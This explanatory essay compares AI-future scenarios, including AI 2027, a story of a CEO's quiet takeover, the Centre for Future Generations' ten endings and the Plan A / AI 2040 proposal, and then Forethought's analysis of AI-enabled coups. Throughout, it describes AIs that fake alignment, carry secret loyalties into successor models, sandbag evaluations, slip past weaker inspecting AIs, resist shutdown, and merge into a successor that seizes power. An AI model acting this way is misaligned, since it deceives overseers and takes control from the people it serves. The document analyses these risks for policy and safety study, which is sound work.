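The slowdown ending gives OpenBrain's chief executive one seat among many on the Oversight Committee. In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published in October 2025, Kastner tells a story in which the chief executive controls everything. It rests on four assumptions:

- Developers solve alignment in time.
- Checking an AI's goals with confidence remains difficult, so nobody notices that the AIs have the wrong loyalties.
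- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The head of that company is hungry for power and takes the opportunity when it comes.

Kastner acknowledges a tension between the first two assumptions. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how developers could be sure of giving it the right ones. Kastner reports that holding both assumptions is still fairly common, especially at the leading AI companies. Safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about the first assumption, and Kastner thinks it may well be false.

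In the story, the chief executive fears in the summer of 2027 that the government is about to push him aside, so he secretly makes OpenBrain's AIs loyal to him. The president then creates an Oversight Committee, which takes over the company's decisions and removes the chief executive's special access. This makes little difference because the committee, of which he is a member, is voting on how to use an AI that already serves him. When some members consider grabbing more power for themselves, the AI talks them out of it.

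OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals in early 2028. Their AIs still compete with OpenBrain's AI for influence, and they limit how much OpenBrain's AI can do for its master without being detected. On the AI's advice, the committee urges the government to put all American computing power into one project to stay ahead of China. The president does so under the Defense Production Act, and the public hears that the companies have formed a partnership. The other chief executives believe they now share power.

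They also distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and insist that their own AIs inspect his. The government agrees, but the inspecting AIs are by now so much weaker than his that they find nothing. Their employers' remaining suspicions look like envy, and some are motivated by it. Veld's story contains a similar inspection, but there the rival is only slightly behind and is still a separate company with its own AI. That inspection is also inconclusive, but it gives the White House enough reason to act. Competitors may therefore be able to expose one another's AIs, but only while they are still close to the leader.

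The chief executive takes power without a coup. His AI improves his public image and quietly undermines his opponents, and an ally of his wins the 2028 presidential election. He then rules like a shogun, with the president as a figurehead, and Chinese diplomats settle matters with him before the two heads of state meet. He controls only the American share of space, because China still has its own superintelligence.

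Kastner remarks that any single group would find it harder to act against the government and civil society if several teams stayed closely matched. This counts against the replacement claim. The chief executive can take over because his rivals are far behind and the government then removes them, so closer rivals would have made his plan harder to carry out.

Kastner's closing notes say that others could end up in the same position, for example the American or Chinese head of state, or a small group. Kastner also writes that if alignment is so hard that only a government-coordinated slowdown can solve it, officials will probably be watching what happens inside the companies, which makes a takeover by a company head less likely. The AI Futures Project's guesses for the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator range from 2% to 20% and apply only to futures that avoid AI takeover.

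### Ten endings from the Centre for Future Generations

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that writes mainly for European policymakers, covers a wider range of futures in *The future of AI*, which has five scenarios with two endings each. It sorts them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and by whether one dominant developer or several competing ones build the most advanced AI. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), who present the same scenarios as a paper in *Advanced AI*, say they want to clarify which assumptions lead to which policy problems "rather than predicting a single outcome".

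The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions about the future, which allow 512 combinations. Its researchers discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into broad types. One question is whether anyone knows a reliable way to give AI its developer's goals even when humans can no longer assess its work. Another is whether there is a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of everyone else. Because these questions are separate, a scenario can have many developers with or without alignment.

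In Kastner's story, OpenBrain leads by three to six months, so it would not be a clear front-runner by the centre's one-year standard. That lead can still be commanding because AI improves so quickly in the story.

In "Plateau", the slowest scenario, AI runs into technical limits and nobody gains decisive power. In one ending, almost everybody can use cheap, useful AI tools. In the other, people strip the safeguards from a freely downloadable model, and a wave of cybercrime follows.

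In "Big AI", a handful of American companies dominate AI, and their agents still need human supervision. In one ending, a European company and open models give customers an alternative. In the other, five American companies are rumoured to have divided the market. Those still in Europe hint that they will leave unless the European Union relaxes its rules. The EU refuses, American companies start to suspend their services, and Europe struggles to keep its digital infrastructure running. Their market position gives the companies this power over Europe, without a coup, superintelligence or a forced merger.

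In "Diplomacy", an AI copies itself out of its developer's control and runs scams, which frightens governments into cooperating. If researchers then solve alignment, a treaty allows a few licensed companies to build advanced AI under inspection, and some people worry about how much power those companies have. If alignment lags, the United States and China stop their companies from releasing stronger models but continue to develop them in secret.

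In "Arms race", the American government brings three leading companies into a secret project and China forms a consortium. The rivalry leads either to a war over Taiwan, which machines fight too fast for human commanders to follow, or to a standoff among American, Chinese and European blocs. In both endings, governments consolidate AI development at home, but no state dominates the others.

"Take-off" is the best test of the replacement claim because it combines superintelligence with many developers. FrontierAI in the United States and UnboundAI in China release superhuman systems within two months of each other. UnboundAI lets anyone download two of its three versions, and by the end of 2029 second-tier companies in both countries also have superintelligent models. By 2030 AI systems are running whole organisations, while human bosses approve the systems' recommendations.

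The scenario then splits according to whether the AIs are aligned. In "The cognitive revolution", the AIs' actions still broadly serve human welfare, though not exclusively. People become rich and healthy but have less and less influence over events. The AIs still consult them, and humanity eventually slows progress to decide what kind of future it wants. In "Loss of control", most of the AIs have only been pretending to be aligned. Their goals conflict, but they avoid open fighting because they fear destroying one another. After months of negotiation they agree to build a single successor, Descendent, whose goals are a weighted compromise among theirs. A few of the AIs have some sympathy for humans, so Descendent sets aside comfortable enclaves for people. It takes everything else, and by 2196 only 220 million people are left.

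Both endings have the same developers up to 2030, and neither puts a small group of humans in charge. In the bad ending, the diversity of the AIs' goals delays the takeover and slightly improves its terms but does not prevent it.

The table compares the scenarios. The last six rows come from the Centre for Future Generations. Where a row covers two endings, the last column gives both.

| Scenario | Developers | Alignment | Consolidation | Final holder of power |
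|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race | OpenBrain, with DeepCent close behind | Fails in both countries | The two AIs build a joint successor | Misaligned AI |
| AI 2027, slowdown | The same | Succeeds in the US, fails in China | Government merges US companies | Oversight Committee, or those to whom it yields |
| Veld | Three US companies within a month, China six months behind | Succeeds at Elaris, fails at OpenBrain and DeepCent | One voluntary merger, one by government order | US-led world government, with two misaligned AIs holding 75% of space |
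| Kastner | OpenBrain three to six months ahead of US rivals | Succeeds, with the AI loyal to one man | Government merges US companies | Head of OpenBrain, in the American sphere |
| Plateau | Many, with open models | Less critical, since AI stays limited | None | Nobody, in both endings |
| Big AI | A few large US companies | Humans still supervise AI | Market dominance without a forced merger | Contested market; or five US companies |
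| Diplomacy | Several in the US and China | Solved in one ending, lagging in the other | Treaty licenses a few companies in one ending | Treaty states and licensed companies; or two rival governments |
| Arms race | Three US companies and a Chinese consortium | Neglected | One national project on each side | Undecided war; or three blocs |
| Take-off, cognitive revolution | Many, with open models | Mostly holds | None | AI systems that consult humans |
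| Take-off, loss of control | Many, with open models | Mostly fails | The AIs build a joint successor | Misaligned AI |

### What the comparison can establish

If the replacement claim is a general rule, these stories contain exceptions to it. AI 2027's race ending and "Loss of control" both have several developers and end in AI takeover, so having several developers is not enough to put humans in charge. It is not necessary for a human power grab either, since Kastner's chief executive succeeds because he has no close competitor. One story is enough to show that a rule has exceptions, provided the story is possible. But stories cannot show how common the exceptions are, and every row of the table is consistent with the weaker claim that human rule is more likely with several developers.

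Alignment appears to predict the outcome better. In every scenario where people rule with the help of a superintelligence, at least one of the AIs is aligned. This is weaker evidence than it looks because it almost follows from the definitions, since people cannot use an AI to rule if it is much more capable than they are and has different goals. Comparing the endings in which alignment succeeds is more informative. Power goes to a committee, one man, a group of treaty states, or AIs that consult the public, so alignment alone does not determine how many people share control.

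Consolidation is more closely connected with rule by a few. In the slowdown ending and in Veld's and Kastner's stories, the American government uses the same statute to merge companies. The leading AI is already secretly loyal to Kastner's chief executive by then, but he dominates the country only after the merger removes his American rivals. All three scenarios begin with several American developers and have only one by the time anyone rules. "Big AI" is a partial exception, since five separate companies can dominate Europe without merging, though their power falls far short of ruling the world.

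The scenarios differ in several ways at once, which makes it harder to tell what caused what. Veld made the race closer and had Agent-4 resist. He also made alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and AI persuasion more important. He kept AI 2027's dates to avoid adding another difference. Separating the effects of his two main changes alone would take four stories. The slowdown ending has distant American rivals and an AI that submits to a shutdown, while Veld's scenario has close rivals and an AI that resists. The two missing stories would pair distant rivals with a resisting AI and close rivals with a submissive one. If Agent-4 had resisted in a world without Elaris, it might have won, and that story would show more clearly than Veld's what the extra companies contribute.

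The scenarios are also not fully independent of one another. Kastner helped Veld devise his scenario, and Veld gave feedback on Kastner's. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, helped with some of Kastner's writing. Daan Juijn, who co-wrote the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, commented on Veld's and Kastner's. Kokotajlo and Lifland advised the centre, though it notes that its advisers do not necessarily endorse the result. The centre also drew on a story about AI that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. These connections may help explain why rival AIs merge into a joint successor in AI 2027 and "Loss of control", and why Veld has them design a common enforcer. The three uses of this device should count as one idea that a group of colleagues finds plausible, not as three separate pieces of evidence.

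The Centre for Future Generations considers it plausible that powerful open models will exist without large-scale misuse. It excluded that combination because misuse is more relevant to policymakers and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. This exclusion partly explains why the table has few scenarios with many capable developers and no disaster.

### Vivid stories and small probabilities

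Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objects to treating this kind of writing as forecasting. His *The “AI 2027” Scenario* calls AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and argues that it persuades through narrative techniques. He compares its effect to the "Linda problem" of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which added details make a story easier to picture but can only lower its probability. After reading a description of a politically engaged woman named Linda, many people judged it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

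To illustrate, Marcus supposes that AI 2027's dark ending needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 5% chance. The probability of all eight is then 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion, and he concludes that being hit by an asteroid is far more likely.

The calculation shows that the exact story is unlikely, but it is weak evidence against that kind of ending. AI takeover could happen in many ways, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of each. The eight steps are also not independent, because an AI that is excellent at research makes the next advance more likely. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that any future will contain many specific events that looked unlikely beforehand. Similarly, the exact Oversight Committee described will almost certainly never exist, but this is very weak evidence about whether a few people will end up controlling AI.

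Lifland told AXRP that AI 2027 was meant to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He and his coauthors tried to pick the most likely option on the large questions, such as whether the AIs are misaligned and how far the government gets involved. They also had to settle smaller questions, such as the AIs' particular goals, and Lifland recalls giving the goals they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Always choosing the most likely next event would also have been misleading. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it will probably happen within several years, but a story that always follows the most likely path will never include it.

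Marcus also complains that AI 2027 offers no serious analysis of alternatives, though he concedes in a footnote that the scenario has a second ending and that his criticism applies only to the darker one. Lifland says the second ending was included partly to show what success would require and partly to keep the authors from seeming too confident. They spent some time trying to write a good ending in which alignment takes longer than a slowdown of two or three months, but gave up because they could not make the geopolitics realistic. So even their favourable case, in which a committee controls an aligned AI, depends on alignment being fairly quick.

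Another of Marcus's complaints is that AI 2027 leaves out the possibility of working with China on safety. This applies less to the Centre for Future Generations, whose "Diplomacy" scenario is built around international cooperation. Marcus also worries that frightening stories about an American race with China encourage both governments to race harder, and none of the scenarios can rule that out.

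The most detailed exchange has been about dates. A physicist writing as titotal criticised the model behind AI 2027's forecasts and argued that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little conceptual or empirical support. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits to some outright errors. Correcting the problems that titotal and another critic found moved one version's median date for a superhuman programmer from August 2027 to November 2029. The AI Futures Project maintains that an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. It compares its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which cannot predict how a war would go but can leave the participants better prepared.

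Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, took Kokotajlo's later forecasts as a retreat. The AI Futures Project replies in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that its members were never confident about 2027 and only considered it the single most likely year. Their forecasts have since moved earlier again. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a leading company's programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a later update shortened the group's forecasts slightly more. The date has limited bearing on who ends up in control. Veld expects much the same dynamics if the events happen in 2030 or 2035, since his plot depends more on how fast AI improves once it can do its own research.

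The project also ran a contest for rival scenarios, to which titotal contributed *Slopworld 2035*. AI stays mediocre and brings stagnation and inequality, and the story ends in nuclear war, with neither a superintelligence nor a ruling committee. Titotal says it is "not a forecast" and probably won't happen. It is still useful because titotal rejects the assumption of rapid progress that AI 2027, Veld and Kastner share.

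Scenarios can also be used to test policies, a more modest aim than forecasting. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends judging a strategy by how it performs across several plausible futures, because neither experts nor forecasting methods can reliably predict which will occur. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* suggests trying to write a plausible story in which a proposed policy improves matters, and noting where the story runs into difficulty. A government merger of AI companies helps in AI 2027's slowdown ending by providing the computing power for a safer AI. But in Kastner's story, the same merger under the same law removes the last companies that could have opposed the chief executive.

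## A plan meant to avoid both endings by keeping many developers

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, a merger provides time to align AI but also leaves a committee in control of it. Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is meant to provide that time without a merger. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while several companies in several countries advance together. Its goal is to avoid both extinction and permanent rule by a few people.

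The group does not expect governments to follow its advice. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo says the group puts the chance of anything like the plan happening at 5% to 20%. Even if that happened, he thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He defends the plan as the least bad available because he thinks that under present conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on people.

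### How the deal would work

In the story, AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 election, and the next president offers China a deal. Neither government trusts the other, so each opens its data centres to the other's inspectors and monitoring devices. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains why the group thinks this could work. Only a few companies design or make AI chips, most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors could trace many of the others through sales records. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips.

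The two governments then forbid a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. The ban is the main protection against AI takeover, because it gives researchers years instead of months to find out whether their AIs are misaligned. It also helps prevent concentrated power by keeping small leads small. This second benefit follows from the warning about steep AI progress given in *total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

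A much longer delay would be dangerous too. Treaties lapse, and a government could use the missing 1.5% of chips to train a military AI in secret. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so the group wants to solve alignment by then.

AI companies would also have to publish nearly all their research. Under the group's *AI 2040 transparency plan*, companies would still own their research data centres, but American and Chinese auditors would make sure that the machines there logged everything. Anyone could request code or experimental results from the logs and buy computing time to test the newest models. The main exception is a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Leaked weights would help covert projects and criminals, so the plan would cap outgoing data at about one megabyte per second to make smuggling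 them out impractical.

Publication should make AI takeover less likely by letting many more researchers examine the latest models and by giving companies less reason to race. For example, a company that replaced readable reasoning with a more capable but opaque method would lose a safety check for an advantage its competitors could copy immediately.

Lagging companies could catch up by reading the leaders' published methods, which would spread power more widely. Publication would also make secret loyalties harder to plant, since outsiders could examine how each AI acquired its goals. A president who ordered companies to make their AIs loyal to the White House in a constitutional crisis would leave evidence. The group admits that the American and Chinese governments could still collude to keep secrets from everyone else.

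Another gap is that people checking for secret loyalties would have to trust the AIs that did the checking. In the discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the group's replies to its critics, a commenter would rather audit a model's weights than its data and code. The group concedes in its answer that most training data would also stay in the closed database, where only AIs could audit it fully.

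Publication would also help covert projects. The group guesses, very roughly, that 67% of new algorithms would reach them, compared with 14% if researchers worked in sealed sites. The group accepts this risk because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and it expects regulators to do better when independent experts can see the evidence.

Kokotajlo thinks that slower progress and published research would let companies in other countries reach the frontier. Having to compete for users would then give them a reason to sell AIs that serve the user. Citizens whose government used AI for propaganda might also be able to turn to a foreign AI. He does not think that having many developers is sufficient by itself, because "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" could still form an oligarchy.

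The last element makes progress reversible. Chips keep accumulating during the deal, so if it collapsed, the race would resume faster than before. Each side therefore builds its new data centres where the other can destroy them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Each also holds switches that can disable the other's chips. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction. It is meant to deter both a reckless race that could end in AI takeover and an attempt by one country to dominate the others.

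### Who holds power on the way to 2040

Control over AI changes several times during the scenario:

| Period | Who develops AI | Who decides how capable it may become |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2029 | Companies racing in secret | Mostly the companies |
| 2029 | Nobody, during a halt of about six months | The American and Chinese governments |
| Early 2030s | Companies in several countries, in monitored data centres | National regulators, under a ceiling that the two governments raise together |
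| Mid-2030s | The same companies, with AIs as good as top human experts | National regulators and the two governments, which freeze the ceiling |
| From 2040 | Aligned AIs, which go on to build superintelligence | Aligned AIs, in consultation with human governments |

Many companies and countries have advanced AI in the 2030s, but the American and Chinese governments mostly decide what they may build. Alexander calls the other countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". In 2031 a Chinese company comes close to an AI that can keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want to ban it because a model that keeps learning can't be fully tested before its release. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. Generally, a practice is banned everywhere if most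 nations, weighted by their "bargaining clout", consider it unsafe.

By 2036 and 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" pays everyone a share of the proceeds from AI. Kokotajlo counts the dividend as a defence against concentrated power because it leaves people with some economic influence after they lose their jobs. He also counts honest AI advisers, which would help voters notice that they were losing influence. He admits that some of the new technology could help concentrate power instead. In the scenario, voters demand that politicians answer questions under reliable lie detectors, but rulers could equally use the detectors to purge potential whistleblowers.

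Around 2040, once researchers are confident of alignment, governments give AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". A president still runs day-to-day policy, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses if someone tries to launch them in a coup. People hand over this power willingly, so it is not an AI takeover, and it would protect them from a human power grab. The arrangement is safe only if the AIs are as aligned as they seem, because AIs that had been deceiving everyone would now control nuclear weapons.

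Kokotajlo says governments could extend the pause for as long as alignment remained unsolved, and Alexander would let the AIs take until 2100 to build superintelligence if they needed to. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the plan, wants a slower handover than the one in the story. Zvi writes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the plan's authors do too. Ngo also complains more broadly that the scenario mixes forecasts with hopes, so readers cannot tell which parts the group recommends. Nor is it clear whether the group wants the two governments to dominate or merely thinks this is the best arrangement they would accept.

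### Whether enforcement would empower two governments

The group praised criticism by Ngo, Tom Davidson and the blogger 1a3orn as constructive, but accused Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, of misrepresenting the plan. Several commenters found much of that accusation unfair. Krier's most relevant objection is that the group worries about companies and underestimates the danger from states, whose machinery enabled most of the horrors of the past. A government that can tap data centres and shut down 90% of the computers used for training has tools for repression. Krier thinks the inspections would detect a country that broke the deal but would not prevent governments from abusing it.

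*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government already has such powers. A president can use the Defense Production Act against a company or block a model with export controls, and officials can look inside data centres. The taps would let the public and foreign governments see what those officials can see. One commenter objected that a president who uses the existing powers suffers politically and may lose in court. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, conceded that the plan would involve governments more in AI, and that this is a drawback for anyone who expects them to behave badly. The group understates the change, since equipment already running in every data centre is easier to abuse than a legal power that a president has to fight for.

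The plan would allow little AI use to be private. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that services keeping no record of customers' conversations could use computing power equal to at most 100,000 of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips worldwide. The limit for use without such privacy is 100 billion chips, a million times as much. The plan would also ban new advanced models that people can download and run themselves. The group expects almost all business and politics to depend on AI by then, so governments would have physical access to nearly everything. The critique adds that nothing holds countries to the privacy rules the way the threat of destruction holds them to the deal.

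Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative the group considered except completely shutting down AI development. He also said Plan A would still work with far more private use and without the ban on downloadable models. If he is right about that, the plan could drop some of its most intrusive rules, though the group fears terrorists would use downloadable models to engineer pandemics.

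A related complaint is that the plan specifies how America and China could wreck each other's economies but not how they would settle a disagreement before doing so. The critique raises the question of whether the idea is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo answered that the group had debated how much structure to propose, that it would welcome a better procedure, and that muddling through under these conditions would still improve on the present. But without a procedure, smaller countries have no guaranteed influence, and the democracies that the group hopes will share control would depend on the goodwill of two stronger governments.

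One commenter on the critique thinks that nothing short of a shutdown would solve the problem. The commenter argues that any plan for spreading power has an otherwise identical version in which the people carrying it out keep the power, and that governments asked to adopt Plan A would serve their own interests better by leaving out the privacy rules. A defender of the plan replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than one global dictator.

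The commenter's argument works better for some parts of the plan than for others. America and China are rivals, so each has a reason to expose secret loyalties in the other's AIs, but neither has much reason to protect the privacy of the other's citizens. Their rivalry can therefore enforce the rules against seizing the world, but it does little to protect people from their own government.

The scenario describes China as a country where power would not concentrate by default. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman replies that this is true only of the global frontier, since AI could still strengthen the Communist Party's hold at home. Krier similarly doubts that the Chinese public would get to see what its regulators were doing and why.

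Vitalik Buterin, who also criticised AI 2027, sees one advantage in the plan's method of enforcement. In remarks Zvi quotes, he distinguishes "pause buttons" by how much power they concentrate. Under mutual destruction, any of two to five governments could shut down advanced computing for everyone, itself included. Other schemes would let the same few governments cut off their opponents while exempting themselves. A government would find it harder to dominate others with a shutdown that also hurts itself, though the LessWrong critique points out that a country less dependent on AI chips could still gain from using it.

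When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo whether publication would stop a president who wanted to become a dictator, he said, "I don't think it's enough." He says power would be less concentrated than under the other plans the group has described, but he does not promise that it would be less concentrated than it is today.

### What happens if the deal breaks down

The enforcement might also fail when governments needed it. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the accumulated chips to fuel stacked beside a fire. The number of chips grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two such increases by 2033 would make it 5² = 25 times faster, and four by 2040 would make it 5⁴ = 625 times faster. An explosion that would originally have taken a year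 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

More companies and countries would also be capable of starting one, so spreading AI widely to protect against an oligarchy means more parties could break the deal. Davidson thinks a successful cheat might have superintelligence within a week.

The group proposed mutually assured compute destruction to address this problem. Davidson doubts that governments would detect cheating fast enough or carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when both sides refrain from attacking, but here each side must be willing to attack and lose its own data centres. The two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy, to keep a cheat from rebuilding. If the United States broke the deal, Chinese leaders might prefer to join the race.

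As a possible remedy, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a cheating country's data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it could put AIs in charge of weapons well before the planned handover. Davidson also suggests freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly, at least at first. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but persuading anyone to destroy existing chips would be much harder.

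A failed deal would also leave China in a much stronger position, with published American algorithms and far more chips than it has today. Davidson thinks China might then win the race, which would probably produce a single global dictator. Still, he is sympathetic to Plan A because he expects it to reduce the danger of AI takeover much more than it raises the danger of Chinese dominance.

### A ban on superintelligence

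Other critics want governments to stop AI development altogether, an option the group calls Plan S. Governments would ban research that needs large amounts of computing power and enforce the ban with declarations and physical inspections. They would not need to read one another's algorithms or monitor what people ask their AIs. A ban would address concentrated power by preventing anyone from building a superintelligence to rule through. Kokotajlo has some sympathy for Plan S and grants that it would spare people much of the upheaval in Plan A.

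Nate Soares of MIRI favours a ban mainly because he fears AI takeover. In comments that Zvi quotes, Soares expects people who use AIs to help with alignment work to reach wrong answers and continue anyway. He thinks Plan A's best chance is that it might produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to a ban.

The group mainly objects that a ban would not last. A new president might abandon it, and if nobody had made progress on alignment in the meantime, the race would resume where it had stopped. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement proposes destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that rebuilding them and training new AIs would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to revive the agreement.

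The reply accepts that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warns about hidden chips. A covert project with 100,000 chips would matter little in Plan A, where everyone else has far more. If the world had destroyed its other chips, the same project might eventually build the only superintelligence. The commenter thinks spies would probably discover it and governments would then bomb it. A ban would thus require less surveillance than Plan A.

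### Why the plan has to protect its developers

Kokotajlo thinks that a race in secret would leave only a few companies with armies of superintelligences, and that those companies might be able to destroy their competitors. If they were all in one country, its government could do the same to other countries, and would have a pressing reason to do so before its advantage disappeared. A race that starts with several developers may therefore not end with several, so the plan has to slow the leaders and publish their methods to keep the others in contention.

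Governments might consolidate the companies even without a race. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why a president who feared superintelligence would leave it in private hands. A presidential candidate who promised to take over the companies could beat one with a more complicated proposal. Plan A keeps the companies in private ownership throughout, although the government merges them in the group's earlier scenario, AI 2027.

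This reasoning contradicts the replacement claim. The group expects rule by a few people when a race or a government has eliminated most of the developers, so keeping many developers is part of its defence against that outcome. Keeping them would not prevent AI takeover, which the group ranks as the greater danger. The group relies on slow progress to prevent takeover, and if Davidson is right about the accumulating chips, each additional frontier developer is another that could end the slow progress.

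## How obedient AI could let a few people seize power, and whether rivals would stop them

Plan A relies on having many developers to guard against rule by a few. How well that would work depends on how a few people could use AI to seize power, since rulers have always needed a lot of human help.

### Why a coup needs followers

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how soldiers make that choice, using a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* describes his close study of seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981.

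Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, where each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, soldiers find it hard to tell whether a coup in progress will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. An officer who cares only about ending up on the winning side should join if the coup will probably succeed, but it will probably succeed only if most other officers join. Officers' shared expectation about whether the coup will succeed can therefore determine whether it does.

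Plotters therefore try to look as though they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has defected. Orbach (2017) compares it to the humorist Northcote Parkinson's advice to sway a hesitant politician by surrounding him with your own supporters until he thinks the vote is settled. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, says that a single battalion has sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army assumed the battalion had won.

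In established democracies, soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so few officers would risk joining a coup. An AI army that obeyed one person would do so whichever side seemed likely to win. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from this difference and identifies three ways advanced AI could make coups easier. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers.

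### Workforces that obey their leaders

One danger is that institutions replace their staff with AI systems loyal to whoever is in charge. Forethought does not expect this to happen automatically, because many people will want AI to follow the law, especially in the military. But even leaders with no plans for a coup have ordinary reasons to want obedient staff.

In an example from Forethought, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical orders too, but managers argue that this would reduce productivity. The AI will later help an executive plant hidden loyalties in its successors if no law forbids doing so. In a military example, robot soldiers learn to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies what they should do when the two conflict.

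Kokotajlo and colleagues describe similar routes in AI 2027's appendix on power grabs. A president could fill the whole executive branch with loyal AI. Where the law required a human official, the president could appoint the most loyal person available and tell them to follow the AI's instructions. After seizing power, a ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped, so human allies would have less reason to expect a lasting reward. The public could no longer pressure the new regime by striking.

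Reliable obedience could also protect a democracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that if developers can align AI to a particular person, they can very probably align it to the rule of law. In a constitutional crisis, military AI could follow its best interpretation of the law or leave the conflict to human soldiers. If everyone knew that military AI would refuse to join a coup, fewer people would attempt one. But a mistake in its instructions could affect the whole army at once, whereas human soldiers each decide for themselves.

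Militaries usually adopt technology slowly. Hadshar finds this more worrying than reassuring, because a long period of slow adoption could give way to a sudden rush before the military had learned to vet AI properly. Plotters would not need a fully automated army. A few loyal drone units might be enough if the plotters also controlled what everyone else believed about who was winning.

### Loyalties that nobody else can see

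In Forethought's main example of secret loyalties, a chief executive replaces human researchers with obedient AIs, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation makes the next one loyal in the same way, and the military eventually buys systems that will carry out a coup on his orders.

The military would presumably test the systems it bought, but by then the AIs developing them might already be compromised and working to get them through the tests. The AIs could also deliberately perform badly in evaluations so that outsiders underestimated how capable the executive's AIs were. Researchers have already built demonstration AIs that hide their goals until they can act on them.

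Training AI to obey the law might not prevent this. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that an executive's order to make future AIs secretly loyal would probably be legal. They compare it to changing an institution's hiring process to favour loyalists, though the AIs could be more consistently loyal than any human recruit. The Oversight Committee's rule against unapproved changes to future AIs' goals directly addresses such orders.

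Forethought also recommends dividing development among different human teams, having several people review the code, and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that tampering can be detected. All these measures require a company to keep some people who can say no to its chief executive. They may also slow its work, which would give a company in a close race a reason to drop them.

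### Abilities that only a few people can use

A small group with much better AI than anyone else might seize power even if the government and army used little AI. The group could use its AI to design weapons without human engineers, who might alert the authorities, or to get unmatched advice on exploiting weaknesses in a constitution. If the army did use autonomous weapons, the group might hack into them.

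Forethought expects access to the best AI to narrow in two ways. The number of leading projects may fall, and fewer people within each project may be able to use what it builds.

The first trend depends partly on the cost of developing a leading model, which was rising about 2.5-fold a year when Forethought published its report in April 2025. By then, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever had the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. On the other hand, one dataset of the most expensive models included four developers between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty afterwards. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability was also falling threefold each year, so poorer developers could often copy leading models a year or two later. Forethought considers this evidence against the trend weaker overall. Copying would be less of a check if progress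 sped up so much that a year's delay left a developer too far behind to catch up.

Fewer people within each AI project could have access to its newest models, even if the number of rival projects stayed the same. AI companies have many human researchers who need these models for their work, but they may lose both their jobs and their access once AI does the research. Safety rules could restrict access further, since a company would have good reasons to keep dangerous abilities away from most of its staff. Its chief executive might still demand unmonitored use, perhaps arguing that monitoring would be inefficient.

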